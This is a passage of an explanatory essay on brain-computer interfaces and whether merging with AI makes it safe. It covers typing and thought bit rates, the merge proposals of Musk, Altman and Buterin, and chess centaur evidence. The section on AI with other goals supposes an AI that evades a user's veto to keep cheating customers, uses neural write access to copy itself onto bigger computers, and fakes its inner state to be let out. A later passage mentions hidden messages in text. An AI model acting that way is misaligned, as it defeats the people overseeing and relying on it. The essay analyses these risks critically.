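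The American company Paradromics has reported a much higher rate in sheep. Paradromics (2026) implanted electrodes in the part of the sheep's brain that processes sound and measured over 200 bits per second. The company describes its rates as 10 to 20 times higher than those in Neuralink's clinical trials. Because the sheep were only hearing sounds, the experiment shows that the electrodes can pick up a lot of information about what an animal hears, but it can't show how fast a mind produces things to say. In September, Paradromics (2026) announced that its first human participant now speaks through the implant in real time and has used it to talk to her grandchildren on the phone.

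### Whether thoughts are waiting to get out

Zheng and Meister argue that people have no backlog of thoughts for a faster connection to release. They reviewed most of a century of measurements and found that people act on roughly 10 bits per second in many kinds of tasks. They calculate this rate from the number of different actions a person could have taken in a given time, counting only differences that affect the result.

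For example, an expert typist produces about 120 words per minute, or 2 words per second. A word has about 5 characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's rate is:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

How hard a typist hits the keys makes no difference, because it doesn't change the text. A typist copying random letters, which each carry far more information than letters in ordinary text, types much more slowly. This suggests that something other than the fingers sets the limit.

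A better test would not depend on finger speed, and blindfolded Rubik's cube competitions come close. The competitor studies the cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so memorising one means taking in 65 bits. In a recent world record of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds looking, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Competitors usually spend about as long looking at the cube as turning it, whereas looking should take far less time if hands were the bottleneck. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

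These rates are for taking in and remembering information, and a person's own ideas might form faster. Zheng and Meister have weaker evidence about ideas. They cite the game Twenty Questions, in which a player thinks of something in a few seconds and others can usually identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million things, so the player chose among up to a million possibilities in a few seconds, at a rate of 10 bits per second or less. This estimate treats all million things as equally likely and counts only the final choice, leaving out anything else that went through the player's mind.

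The figure of 10 bits per second is also rough. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with reading at 28 to 45. Its estimates for speech are 13, assuming each character carries 1 bit, and 39, from a study of 17 languages that estimated information per syllable. An implant may therefore offer some improvement. If thought ran at 50 bits per second and typing at 10, a perfect implant could make a person's output five times faster, though people can already get much of that gain by talking to the computer.

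Faster output would also help less than it seems, because people spend most of their working time on other things. Suppose an engineer types for a quarter of the day and spends the rest reading, thinking and waiting. If typing took no time, the engineer would get a third more done. Computers already do the plotting and converting that took up so much of Licklider's day, and they do it without brain implants.

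Zheng and Meister use the term "Musk illusion" for people's feeling that they have much more to say than they can get out. At 10 bits per second, a person could do or think any one of about a thousand things in the next second. Because each of them is available, it feels as if they are all there at once, but they happen one at a time.

### The replies to Zheng and Meister

The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the estimate omits the unconscious control of movement. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, summarise the two neuroscientists' argument that such control occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Keeping your balance on a rocky path, for example, takes constant small corrections that a count of conscious decisions would leave out. This is a good objection to a claim about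 the whole brain, but it does little to support Musk's case, because people don't need to communicate those corrections to an AI. When Zimmer (2024) interviewed him, Sauerbrei called the argument for the estimate "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

Matt Angle of Paradromics, who has a commercial interest in fast implants, replies that an implant may still need to record data quickly even if the mind is slow. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. He is right about this, and Neuralink's 200 million bits per second may be a sensible amount to record to get 8 bits per second out.

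Angle also argues that bit rate is a poor guide to what patients want. Describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, even with only 14 groups of joints and ten positions for each. A patient could send a robot arm a few words and let it work out the movements, but many would rather control it themselves. That preference is a strong reason to build better implants for paralysed people. On Musk's premise, however, Angle largely agrees with Zheng and Meister. If they are right about the rate of behaviour, he says, a 1959 telephone modem running at 100 bits per second could transmit everything a person wanted to do.

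Jiang raises the possibility most favourable to Musk, that a faster stream of plans or meanings could exist inside the brain. Nobody has measured one, because all the estimates come from people using ordinary bodies to do fixed tasks. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the speed limit, but he also said that nobody really knows why the limit exists. Without an explanation, it is hard to be sure that electronics couldn't get round it. It would still be odd if a much faster stream left no trace in the cube and card records, where people have every reason to use it.

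An implant could also get more out of the brain by reading things that the person never decided to send. Jiang lists words that someone considered and rejected, movements they prepared and then cancelled, and emotions they haven't mentioned. An AI system might use such signals to detect that the user was confused before the user said so. This is similar to Long's suggestion that brain data could help to align a separate AI.

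But people don't mean to communicate the words they reject. If the machine waits for the person to confirm what it has read, the speed of conscious choice limits the connection again. If it doesn't wait, it may act on an impulse that the person would have suppressed a moment later. For example, someone might think of an insult and decide not to say it, but a faster connection could send it anyway. So a person whose merge ran much faster than conscious choice would lose some control over what the merged mind does.

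### How the rates compare

| Channel | Bits per second | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Speech implant at 62 words per minute | 5 | Text, at 1 bit per character |
| Typing at 120 words per minute | 10 | Text, at 1 bit per character |
| Neuralink cursor, best users | Just over 10 | Clicks on a grid |
| Speech at 160 words per minute | 13 | Text, at 1 bit per character |
| Speech, average of 17 languages | 39 | Syllables |
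| Link between two Nvidia Blackwell chips | 7,200,000,000,000 | Raw data in one direction |

The best brain implants transmit information as fast as a good typist but more slowly than a person talking. The link between chips of a kind that AI companies use in large numbers is about 700 billion times faster than the typist. If an implant quadrupled the typist's output, the link would still be about 175 billion times faster.

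The comparison is slightly biased against the brain, because the figure for the chips includes every bit they could send, useful or not, while the human figures include only choices that matter. Neuralink's electrodes already record 200 million bits per second if every bit is counted, and the chip link is only about 35,000 times faster. Engineers might close that gap one day, but that would give them a very good recording of the brain without making the person choose any faster.

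At 10 bits per second, someone awake for 16 hours can make 576,000 bits' worth of choices, or about 115,000 words of English text, the length of a long novel. That would be plenty for telling a machine what you want but far too little for checking what it does, since the two chips could exchange the same amount of data in less than a ten-millionth of a second.

Low data rates are enough to restore lost abilities. Arbaugh regained much of his independence with less than a tenth of the data rate Vinge had in mind for stroke patients.

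### Getting information in

Musk's argument is about output, but a merged mind would also need to receive information from the machine. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom doubted that an implant would help much. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the cortex specialises in making sense of them. People learn slowly because extracting meaning from data takes time, and a cable into the brain would deliver more data without speeding that up. Bostrom thought healthy people could get most of an implant's benefits from a computer outside the body, without the risk of infection or bleeding.

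Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that a screen already delivers information from the internet to the brain. To improve on reading, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are a long way from understanding the "data format" in which the brain stores them. They also worry that a partial understanding of that format would give AI researchers ideas before it helped patients.

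Brains probably don't share a format. Each one develops its own way of representing things as it learns, so a pattern that means "violin" in one person's cortex may mean nothing in another's. Skills would be even harder to transfer. Jiang explains that injecting them, as Martins and colleagues hoped to do, would be difficult even with perfect stimulation, because a pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. Someone with shorter fingers who received the same pattern would hit the wrong keys.

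Bostrom allowed for a more hopeful possibility, that the brain might gradually learn to use an implant left in place for years, without anyone having to decode the brain's signals. Children learn to see and talk without instructions for their neurons. The idea deserves more attention than critics usually give it, because it removes the need for a common format. But someone would still have to write the computer's software, and nobody knows what it should do with signals from the cortex to make a person better at solving problems.

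A large gain in thinking would probably also take over a million connections, and today's implants make fewer than 10,000. The million figure is a guess based on the fact that about half of the human brain is white matter, the long-distance wiring between regions, compared with about a tenth in rodents. If the human brain uses that much wiring, a few thousand extra connections are unlikely to make much difference. Going from Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes to a million would take ten doublings, or twenty years at one doubling every two years.

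Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. If each electrode killed a hundred neurons, a million electrodes would kill a hundred million, which is less than 1 per cent of the 16 billion in the cortex. But the damage would be concentrated around the electrodes, in the circuits that the implant was supposed to work with. Electrodes also can't reproduce the two-way chemical signalling between neurons, which may be important for learning, though grafted living neurons might be able to.

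### A test of Musk's premise

The trials so far have met their goals. Implants have let paralysed people use computers, and people who could not speak have been able to talk to their families. Researchers have measured clicks, words, errors and hours of use, but not whether an implant improves reasoning, which is not what the patients volunteered for.

It would not be hard to design a study that did. Volunteers would work on difficult problems with the help of an AI system, sometimes through the implant and sometimes by keyboard or voice, and the researchers would compare the solutions. The volunteers would need healthy hands and voices. Someone like Arbaugh would probably do much better with the implant, but only because his alternative is a stick held in the mouth.

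Brain surgery on healthy people is hard to justify for a device about as fast as a computer mouse. According to Contrary Research, Neuralink plans to explore enhancement only after the implant has proved consistently safe in patients. The LINK trial could therefore succeed completely and lead to an approved product without anyone learning whether a faster connection makes people more intelligent.

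## Merging as a defence against superintelligent AI: the proposals of Musk, Altman and Buterin

Musk wants a faster connection between brains and computers because he thinks it would make AI safe. He sees a superintelligent machine as dangerous largely because it is separate from people, and thinks someone joined closely enough to it would have little to fear. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have made similar arguments. All three expect somebody to build superintelligence eventually, and they want people to be part of it. Merging would keep people safe only if the machine's goals matched its user's, and none of the three gives a good reason to expect that they would.

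### Musk's claim that "we are the AI"

Musk explained the idea to Altman (2016) in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, an interview from OpenAI's first year, when both men were involved in it. His main fear then was that a company or a dictator might get sole control of a powerful AI, or that a country's spies might steal it. Musk wanted to spread the technology widely and give people a fast link between the cortex and their computers, so that each of them could merge with an AI. If everyone who wanted this could have it, he said, "we solve the control problem as well", because "we are the AI, collectively". The control problem is how to stay in charge of a machine more intelligent than you are. He added that he was predicting this outcome more than advocating it, and that somebody else might think of a better one.

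By the following spring, Musk was also worried about what an AI might do by itself. In Tim Urban's Wait But Why article *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), he said that the more an AI is "other", the more likely it is to turn on people, and that if communicating with people is too slow, it will carry on without them. With a tight enough connection to the brain, he said, the AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, a group of older brain structures involved in emotions and drives.

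Urban tried to imagine what this would be like. Hungry people say "I'm hungry", although hunger comes from the limbic system and most of their thinking happens in the cortex. In the same way, someone whose AI layer solved a problem would say "I got it". If the AI disagreed with a plan, the person would feel conflicted about it. Urban had trouble keeping the idea clear. One night it made sense to him that the AI would be him, but when he tried to explain this to a friend the next day, he was again thinking of it as something he would communicate with.

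Even if Urban's description is right, an AI could feel like part of you while working towards goals you don't share. In the same article, he imagines a hacker using a brain interface to change someone's vote, and points out that the victim would never know. The planted opinion would feel like the victim's own, just as the AI's solution would. Users who can't tell the AI's thoughts from their own are less likely to notice when its goals conflict with theirs than people who read its advice on a screen.

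The comparison with the limbic system has a similar weakness. Musk told Altman that he had never met anyone who wanted to get rid of either their cortex or their limbic system. But the two evolved together in one body and die with it, whereas an AI running in a data centre would outlive its user. The blogger niplav also objects, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), that the layers of the brain are a poor model for a person joined to something more intelligent that has different goals.

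Musk's plan also depends on timing. He told Urban that digital superintelligence shouldn't get too far ahead of the merged interface, and that healthy people might be able to use such an interface in 8 to 10 years, between 2025 and 2027. At the end of 2026, Neuralink's users are still trial participants with serious disabilities. Urban asked whether even a whole-brain interface would be enough, given how much faster computers think. Musk replied that it wouldn't solve every problem but was "directionally correct".

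### Altman's two species

Altman (2017), in a blog post also called *The Merge*, argued for merging as a way to avoid conflict, a reason that has little to do with bandwidth. He wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant, because only one can be. He thought a merge was "probably our best-case scenario", and wanted a single team whose members all cared about each other's well-being. Without a merge, he thought humanity might be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed.

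Altman defined a merge loosely, to include both electrodes in the brain and everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He believed that it had already begun, since people took instructions from their phones and social media feeds determined how they felt.

Altman argued that humans and AI would come into conflict because both would want the same thing. Connecting them wouldn't stop them wanting it, just as kinship hasn't stopped brothers from fighting wars over a throne. The single team he proposed would avoid conflict because its members cared about each other, but he didn't explain how merging with an AI would make the AI care about anyone.

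His own examples suggest that it might not. In the 2017 post he wrote that he found the algorithms hard to resist and had become addicted to the internet. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman cites social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI, because they are so good at keeping people scrolling against their long-term wishes. So by Altman's account the merge is under way, and some of the AI that people are merging with is misaligned. A feed connected directly to the brain would presumably be even harder to resist.

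By 2025 he had also reordered the steps to put solving the alignment problem first, followed by making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He still expects some people to "plug in", but he no longer relies on this to keep them safe.

Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* makes the more basic objection that Altman's good outcome would itself be human extinction. Whether that is fair depends on how much would be left of the people who merged.

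### Merge Labs

Altman has since helped to found Merge Labs to work on the idea. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced in January that OpenAI was among the company's first investors, and that Altman was one of its six co-founders "in a personal capacity". Three of the others, Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, research brain interfaces.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) reports that Merge Labs raised $252 million according to Bloomberg, or $250 million according to TechCrunch. Bain Capital and the video-game entrepreneur Gabe Newell also invested. Five months earlier, before the company launched, the Financial Times had reported a valuation of $850 million, according to The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds*.

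Merge Labs plans to use molecules that interact with neurons rather than electrodes in the brain. Ultrasound that reaches deep into the head would carry the data, according to Hypebeast's *OpenAI Leads $252 Million USD Bet on Sam Atlamn's Merge Labs*. Medical devices would come first, and products for everyday use might take decades.

Another company, Aleph, explains one way to read a brain with ultrasound in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026). When neurons fire, more blood flows to them. Ultrasound scatters off red blood cells, so a scanner can map the flow and show which parts of the brain are active, potentially at a million points less than a millimetre across. The best results so far come from people with part of the skull removed. In June 2026 Aleph published a detailed image made through an intact skull, but it showed the brain's blood vessels, not its activity. Blood flow also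 takes a few seconds to respond to neurons, which is too slow for a rapid exchange with a computer. Merge Labs' molecules might give a quicker signal.

OpenAI will supply AI models as well as money. It expects these interfaces to need AI that can "interpret intent" and cope with "limited and noisy signals". This AI would decide what the user meant, and would have to guess more when the signal was poorer. Users would have to trust it before they could use the interface to control any other AI. OpenAI presents the technology as a more natural way to use AI, and doesn't claim it would protect anyone from superintelligence.

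### Buterin's loop of milliseconds

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) turned to merging after finding problems with two other plans. One was to let a single organisation build superintelligence on everyone's behalf. He ran nine Twitter polls asking whether people would prefer to give such an organisation a ten-year head start or to delay superintelligence by ten years for everybody, and the delay won every time.

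The other plan was to have many competing AIs, so that none could dominate. Buterin knows a similar problem from Ethereum, whose developers try to stop any one program from running most of the network. It took deliberate effort to cut the leading program's share from over 70 per cent to under 45. He fears that if AIs improve themselves, the strongest could pull so far ahead that nothing would restore the balance. His concern also applies to Musk's plan, in which billions of human-AI pairs keep each other in check, because one pair might have a much better AI than the rest.

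Buterin would rather build AI that people think with. His first example is an AI version of Photoshop, in which the artist and the program can improve a picture together, whereas many image generators take a single instruction and do the rest themselves. A brain interface would make this collaboration much closer by cutting the loop between person and machine "from seconds to milliseconds", and would make it easier to ask the machine for help. If people can easily give feedback at every step, they have less reason to leave the high-level planning to the AI, which makes the AI less likely to do something that nobody wanted.

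Buterin's argument is better than Musk's or Altman's because it gives the person a definite job. However, although the message would travel in milliseconds, the person might still need ten seconds to judge a proposal. Buterin imagines an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people do. In those ten seconds it could do nearly three hours' worth of human thinking, so its owner would still have a strong incentive to let it plan alone.

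People can react in a fraction of a second to some mistakes, such as a face painted green. It is much harder to spot that a business plan will go wrong in three years, and someone who approved the plan in milliseconds would be guessing.

Buterin acknowledges that the devices would read and write people's minds, that the changes might be irreversible, and that powerful people might benefit most. He argues that all of these problems would be worse with superintelligent AIs independent of humans. He also argues that a security-minded open-source movement should lead the work instead of private companies and venture capital funds. Merge Labs is a private company with investors of the kind he wanted to avoid.

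### When the AI has other goals

Niplav looked for a clear explanation of how merging would make AI safer, asked in two online communities, and found none. Niplav says they are neither a neuroscientist nor an alignment researcher, but the resulting essay is unusually thorough about what "merging" could mean.

A person could supply the AI's values. The AI would present possible outcomes, the person would signal how good each one was, and the AI would try to bring about the best. Reading the values directly from the brain would be hard, because brains probably don't store what people ultimately want separately from their habits and their means of getting it. Alternatively, the person could do part of the thinking. Long-term planning is an obvious candidate, since a misaligned AI might do the most damage there. This is close to Buterin's proposal. The person could also veto the AI's actions.

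Someone with a keyboard can already do all of these things, so Niplav thinks that most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction. If nobody knows how to align an AI by interacting with it slowly, it isn't clear why interacting faster would help.

A faster interface also gives only a temporary advantage. If it makes people twice as good at supervising an AI, the benefit is gone once the AI becomes twice as capable. More generally, if the AI's capability doubles every *d* months, the benefit of a *k*-fold improvement in supervision lasts *d* × log₂ *k* months.

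| Improvement in the person | AI doubles every month | AI doubles every six months | AI doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year |
| 10 times | 3 months | 20 months | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 months | 5 years | 10 years |

Capability has no agreed unit, so these figures are only a rough guide. A person could keep up with the AI by improving as fast as it did, but the improvement would have to come from the machine part of the merged mind, which somebody would have to align.

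A veto is useful only while the person keeps it. Suppose a merged AI is trying to make as much money as possible, and its user sometimes stops it from cheating customers. Each veto reduces the money it makes, so it has a reason to get round the user, even if it isn't hostile to them. An AI with almost any goal that differs from the user's would have a similar reason. Niplav concludes that merging can help only if the AI is already aligned, or if it doesn't pursue a goal without limit.

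Current AI systems may not be maximisers, and niplav assumes a maximiser mostly because other kinds of goal-seeking are hard to describe mathematically. But this does little to support merging, because an AI that let people overrule it would be much safer than one that didn't, whether or not it was connected to a brain.

If the AI does have other goals, a connection that writes to the brain increases the danger. An AI confined to a computer has to persuade people to help it. People have some resistance to persuasion, because their ancestors lived among others who tried to manipulate them, but neurons have evolved no comparable defence against hostile signals. An AI with access to its owner's neurons could use the owner to set up copies of itself on more powerful computers.

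Limiting the connection to a few brain regions would reduce the danger but also remove much of the benefit. A connection that could only read brain activity would prevent this kind of takeover, though the AI might still mislead its user in other ways. For example, if it knew how researchers inspected its inner workings, it could rearrange them so that it seemed to be suffering and to need letting out.

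The researcher Carl Shulman comes to the same conclusion in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023), a short reply to a blog post. He writes that read-write access to human brains doesn't seem like the thing to give an AI you don't trust.

### When the AI is already aligned

If the AI already shares its user's goals, merging adds little safety. Shulman points out that an advanced AI trying to help would understand very well what people told it in ordinary speech. An implant might make the AI more convenient to use, but the safety would come from the work already done to align it.

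In 2016 Musk described a slightly different danger, in which the AI does exactly what its owner wants and the owner is a dictator. Giving everybody else an AI could help in this case, because they could use it to defend themselves. Urban compares this to a world where everyone is Superman, so that no single Superman can do much harm. But the protection would come from having the AI, and people could get most of it from one that ran on a laptop.

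Buterin also sees a reason to merge with AI even if it is friendly. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he worried that people would otherwise have no say over the future, however well the machines looked after them. Wiblin replied that he had enjoyed being a child, when adults took care of everything in ways he didn't understand, and could imagine enjoying that again. Buterin thought many people would rather live harshly as a lion than peacefully as a sheep, and gave the example of people with tens of millions of dollars who don't retire. He may be right about what many people want, which would make merging attractive but no safer.

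### Supervision and people with a stake

The best argument for merging as a safety measure is more modest than any of the three proposals. A human supervisor connected to an AI might be able to follow its reasoning as it happened and notice problems, such as a message hidden in innocent-looking text. This could help a good deal if the AI was only slightly misaligned or its abilities were growing slowly. It would work best as an extra check on an AI that people had already tried hard to align, and with a connection that couldn't write to the supervisor's brain.

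But people trying to make AI more powerful could use the same interfaces, and niplav saw no reason to expect safety researchers to gain more from them, unless a company with a big lead in the technology shared it only with those researchers. Overall, niplav's estimate of how valuable brain-interface research is for alignment rose by about half, but niplav still preferred interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems.

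Merging could also give people more of a stake in how AI turns out. Urban expects that millions of people who thought with AI would understand it better and could use it to defend themselves. Buterin told Wiblin that a large brain-interface industry would have a financial reason to argue that fully separate AI was the dangerous kind. So far, this is unlikely because Altman and Musk, who back the industry, have little to gain from a campaign against separate AI. OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs, but Altman also describes OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company", and Musk's AI business makes Grok.

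People might also have little choice about merging. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* supports developing these devices because augmentation is "likely the only way" to keep up with what AI will unleash, although nobody knows whether it would be enough. Its greatest worry is that people may be unable to opt out. Musk's plan was to let anyone merge who wanted to, but someone who gets an implant to keep their job isn't in a good position to insist on a safe one.

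### Shulman's weeks or months

Shulman was replying to *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 post arguing that people must expand their minds before they lose control of AI. Its author guessed that expanding minds would take about 15 years and that people would lose control in about six, and wanted more funding and research to close the gap. Others thought even 15 years was much too optimistic. One commenter, who had left a neuroscience PhD to work on AI, had come to think that substantial enhancement was 50 to 75 years away.

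Shulman doubted that the available methods of enhancement, even if they arrived in time, would let people keep up with AGI "for more than a few weeks or months", because AI would be improving rapidly while brains stayed much the same. He expected that a human-AI cyborg would soon be effectively an AI system. He thought the main bottleneck was how fast people think, which fits Zheng and Meister's evidence that people don't have a backlog of thoughts that a faster connection would release. He also expected only small gains from implants in adults, because many differences in ability come from early brain development.

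Shulman's estimate is a judgement about the pace of AI research, and he gives no calculation for it. The table above suggests how much the estimate depends on that pace. A tenfold improvement in people would last about three months if AI doubled in capability every month, but more than three years if it doubled once a year. Shulman could therefore be wrong by a large factor if AI research ran into obstacles. Slower progress alone would not let merging keep people level with AI permanently, because AI would eventually overtake any one-off gain.

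A few months could still be valuable if people used them well. Shulman thinks enhancement would mainly help by improving early decisions, above all about how to align the first AGI. Large numbers of people would need it before AGI existed, and the devices of 2026 offer healthy people almost nothing. He also suggests that American and Chinese leaders could use brain-reading to check that they were being honest with each other about a treaty on AGI. This would not require anyone to become more intelligent, but both governments would have to trust the device, and both leaders would have to let a rival read their brains.

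Shulman expects that if people aligned an advanced AGI, it could quickly develop uploading, which he thinks would probably be far more powerful than any brain interface. If so, it would make sense to align AI first and expand human minds afterwards, which is the order Altman adopted in 2025.

### A plane built around a bird

Wiblin used an analogy to put the problem of competition to Buterin. If you wanted to fly from New York to London as fast as possible, you wouldn't build a plane around a bird, because the bird would only slow it down. He expects that the pressure that makes companies and countries adopt AI would also make them drop the human part of a merged mind.

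Buterin replied that flying is easy to specify, whereas success in the real world often depends on politics, and people evolved to deal with allies, rivals and liars. This ability is an advantage for as long as people remain better at politics than machines. He also said that engineers are already building the plane around a bird, because they train AI on enormous amounts of human-made text and video. This shows that human knowledge is useful to an AI, but the AI can learn from it without being connected to a living person.

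He accepted that competition was a serious worry, and that the winners might be those most willing to leave every decision to the machines. Wiblin thought the only way to prevent this was to ban AI that had no human part, which he called "a heavy lift". Needing such a ban is especially awkward for Buterin, because his case for merging starts from the belief that only a powerful world government could stop every small group from building superintelligence. Enforcing Wiblin's ban would take the same kind of government, which could stop people from building the dangerous AI whether or not anyone had merged.

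## What human-machine teams show about keeping the human part

Nobody can test Wiblin's prediction on merged minds, because none exist. But people have worked in teams with strong programs for almost thirty years, and chess players have recorded the results. A person and a program together were once better at chess than either alone. That advantage shrank as the programs improved, and by about 2017 it had almost disappeared. In other kinds of work, people tend to improve the team's results when they are better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI is better.

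### Chess teams from 1998 to 2017

In 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The following year he tried playing with a computer's help, in a format he called Advanced Chess. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, he played six games against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. Both men could use chess programs, called *engines*, to explore the moves they were considering.

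Kasparov wrote in a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books that having an engine to catch tactical blunders during the match let him concentrate on strategy. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, but this match ended 3–3 because the engines cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs who directed three computers very skillfully. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with machines could matter more than chess talent or computing power.

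The teams' lead over engines was probably never large. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a 2013 engine to judge moves from freestyle tournaments held from 2005 to 2008 and moves by engines playing alone in the same years. Of the 100 performances that most often matched the 2013 engine's choices, 85 were by freestyle teams. But when Regan measured the size of the mistakes, the teams did slightly worse than the engines, though many of the engines had more time to calculate.

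In February 2014, thirty players began a long online chess tournament in which they could play each round as a human-machine team or let an engine play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that after 18 of the 29 rounds, the teams led the engines 53.5 to 42.5, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. The teams scored about 65 per cent with the white pieces, which move first, and about 45 per cent with black. One privately developed engine on powerful hardware was even with the teams, with four wins each and 22 draws.

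People helped by comparing engines that disagreed, choosing openings that would trouble a particular opponent and giving critical positions more time. They also made mistakes in operating the computers. In one game Erdogan Günes missed a winning move because he trusted his engines, which rated it as a draw. His opponent noticed the move while waiting, because another engine was analysing it. When Nickel's team tested the position later, one popular engine ran for 80 minutes before its rating showed any merit in the move. A more sceptical player could therefore still have improved on the engines' choice in 2014.

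Three years later the gap had almost closed. In *$20,000 ICUC*, a forum discussion of a 2017 tournament, a player called Ozymandias described the difference between the two leading teams and the best engines as "negligible", and said that team play was now more about style than strength. Another entrant disagreed, saying he could still pick the aggressive move when several engines suggested different ones.

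That December, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in under a day and beat the strongest conventional engine. Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017) concluded that the human "now adds absolutely nothing" to a human-machine chess team, or "centaur". But AlphaZero had played another engine rather than a team, so the 2017 tournament is better evidence for this. By 2024 a program had also taken over the job of choosing between engines. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a system that combines up to ten versions of AlphaZero, switches to another when one gets stuck, and plays better than AlphaZero alone.

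Kasparov thought computers had become too strong for people by about 2004, so the human half of a team stayed useful for roughly another decade. This fits fairly well with a more general prediction by the writer Gwern Branwen, reported in *Gwern about centaurs*, that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years before the person became a liability.

### Correspondence chess and the problem of draws

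In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move, and the game's international federation lets them use engines. If people were failing to help only because they were slow, they should help more here.

For a while, people playing correspondence chess with engines could still find good moves that the engines missed. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, gives examples in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In 2017 he beat the Russian champion with a new move he had prepared before the game, which both people and engines had overlooked. After engines based on neural networks arrived, Edwards won his world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. An earlier champion, Hans Berliner, had finished with twelve more wins than losses.

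In another game from the same final, Edwards had a plan the engines couldn't find. He spent dozens of moves shuffling his pieces to lure a pawn forward, but finishing the plan would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and his opponent could have claimed a draw after fifty. He had to try something else, and the game was drawn anyway. He thinks such very long manoeuvres may be the main thing people can still contribute.

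The next final ran from November 2022 to August 2025. According to Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 126 games ended in draws, and the only ten wins came because one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died suddenly. Ten people shared the title.

These draws are weaker evidence against the value of human help than they seem. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, nobody can improve on an engine that rarely makes a mistake. A good human idea and a useless one would both end in a draw. Correspondence chess therefore can't show whether people would still help with tasks such as medical research, where there is plenty of room to do better. It does show that people stopped winning even with unlimited time to consult an engine.

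### The evidence from other work

One commenter on Gwern's prediction objected that chess has fixed rules, a limited choice of moves and no hidden information, unlike most of what people do. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had willingly generalised from chess when it favoured human-machine teams. That is a fair criticism of them, but it doesn't answer the objection.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides a broader test by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did alone and together. The paper reports its 370 results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

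| Comparison | Average *g* | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 | Yes |
| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | Yes |
| – in decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | Yes |
| – in creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | No |
| – where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 | Yes |
| – where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 | Yes |
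| – where the experimenters divided the work in advance | +0.22 | No |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the team usually did worse than the better partner, human or AI, would have done alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.23 means that the average team did worse than about 59 per cent of attempts by the better partner.

The gain in creative work rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between creative work and decisions is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative tasks combine some insight, which people can supply, with a lot of routine filling-in, which AI can do. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and then the person had the final say.

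In one of the experiments, combining people with an AI gave worse results than the AI alone on one task and better results on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent, so the people would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the team 90 per cent. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine.

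The overall averages are out of date because AI has improved enormously since June 2023, but the effect of relative skill matters more now. When a model overtakes people at a task, that task moves from the group where teams gained to the group where they lost. Repeating the experiments with 2026 models would probably show more losses in decision-making, unless people have become much better at knowing when to defer to the AI. However, results varied a great deal between experiments, and the analysis left out tasks that neither the person nor the AI could do alone.

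The best case for keeping people in the team may be the experiments that gave the human and the machine separate parts of the job. There were only three, too few to establish a gain, but they test Kasparov's lesson from 2005 more directly than the other experiments do. Oddly, researchers had rarely tried dividing the work this way.

### What a human step costs

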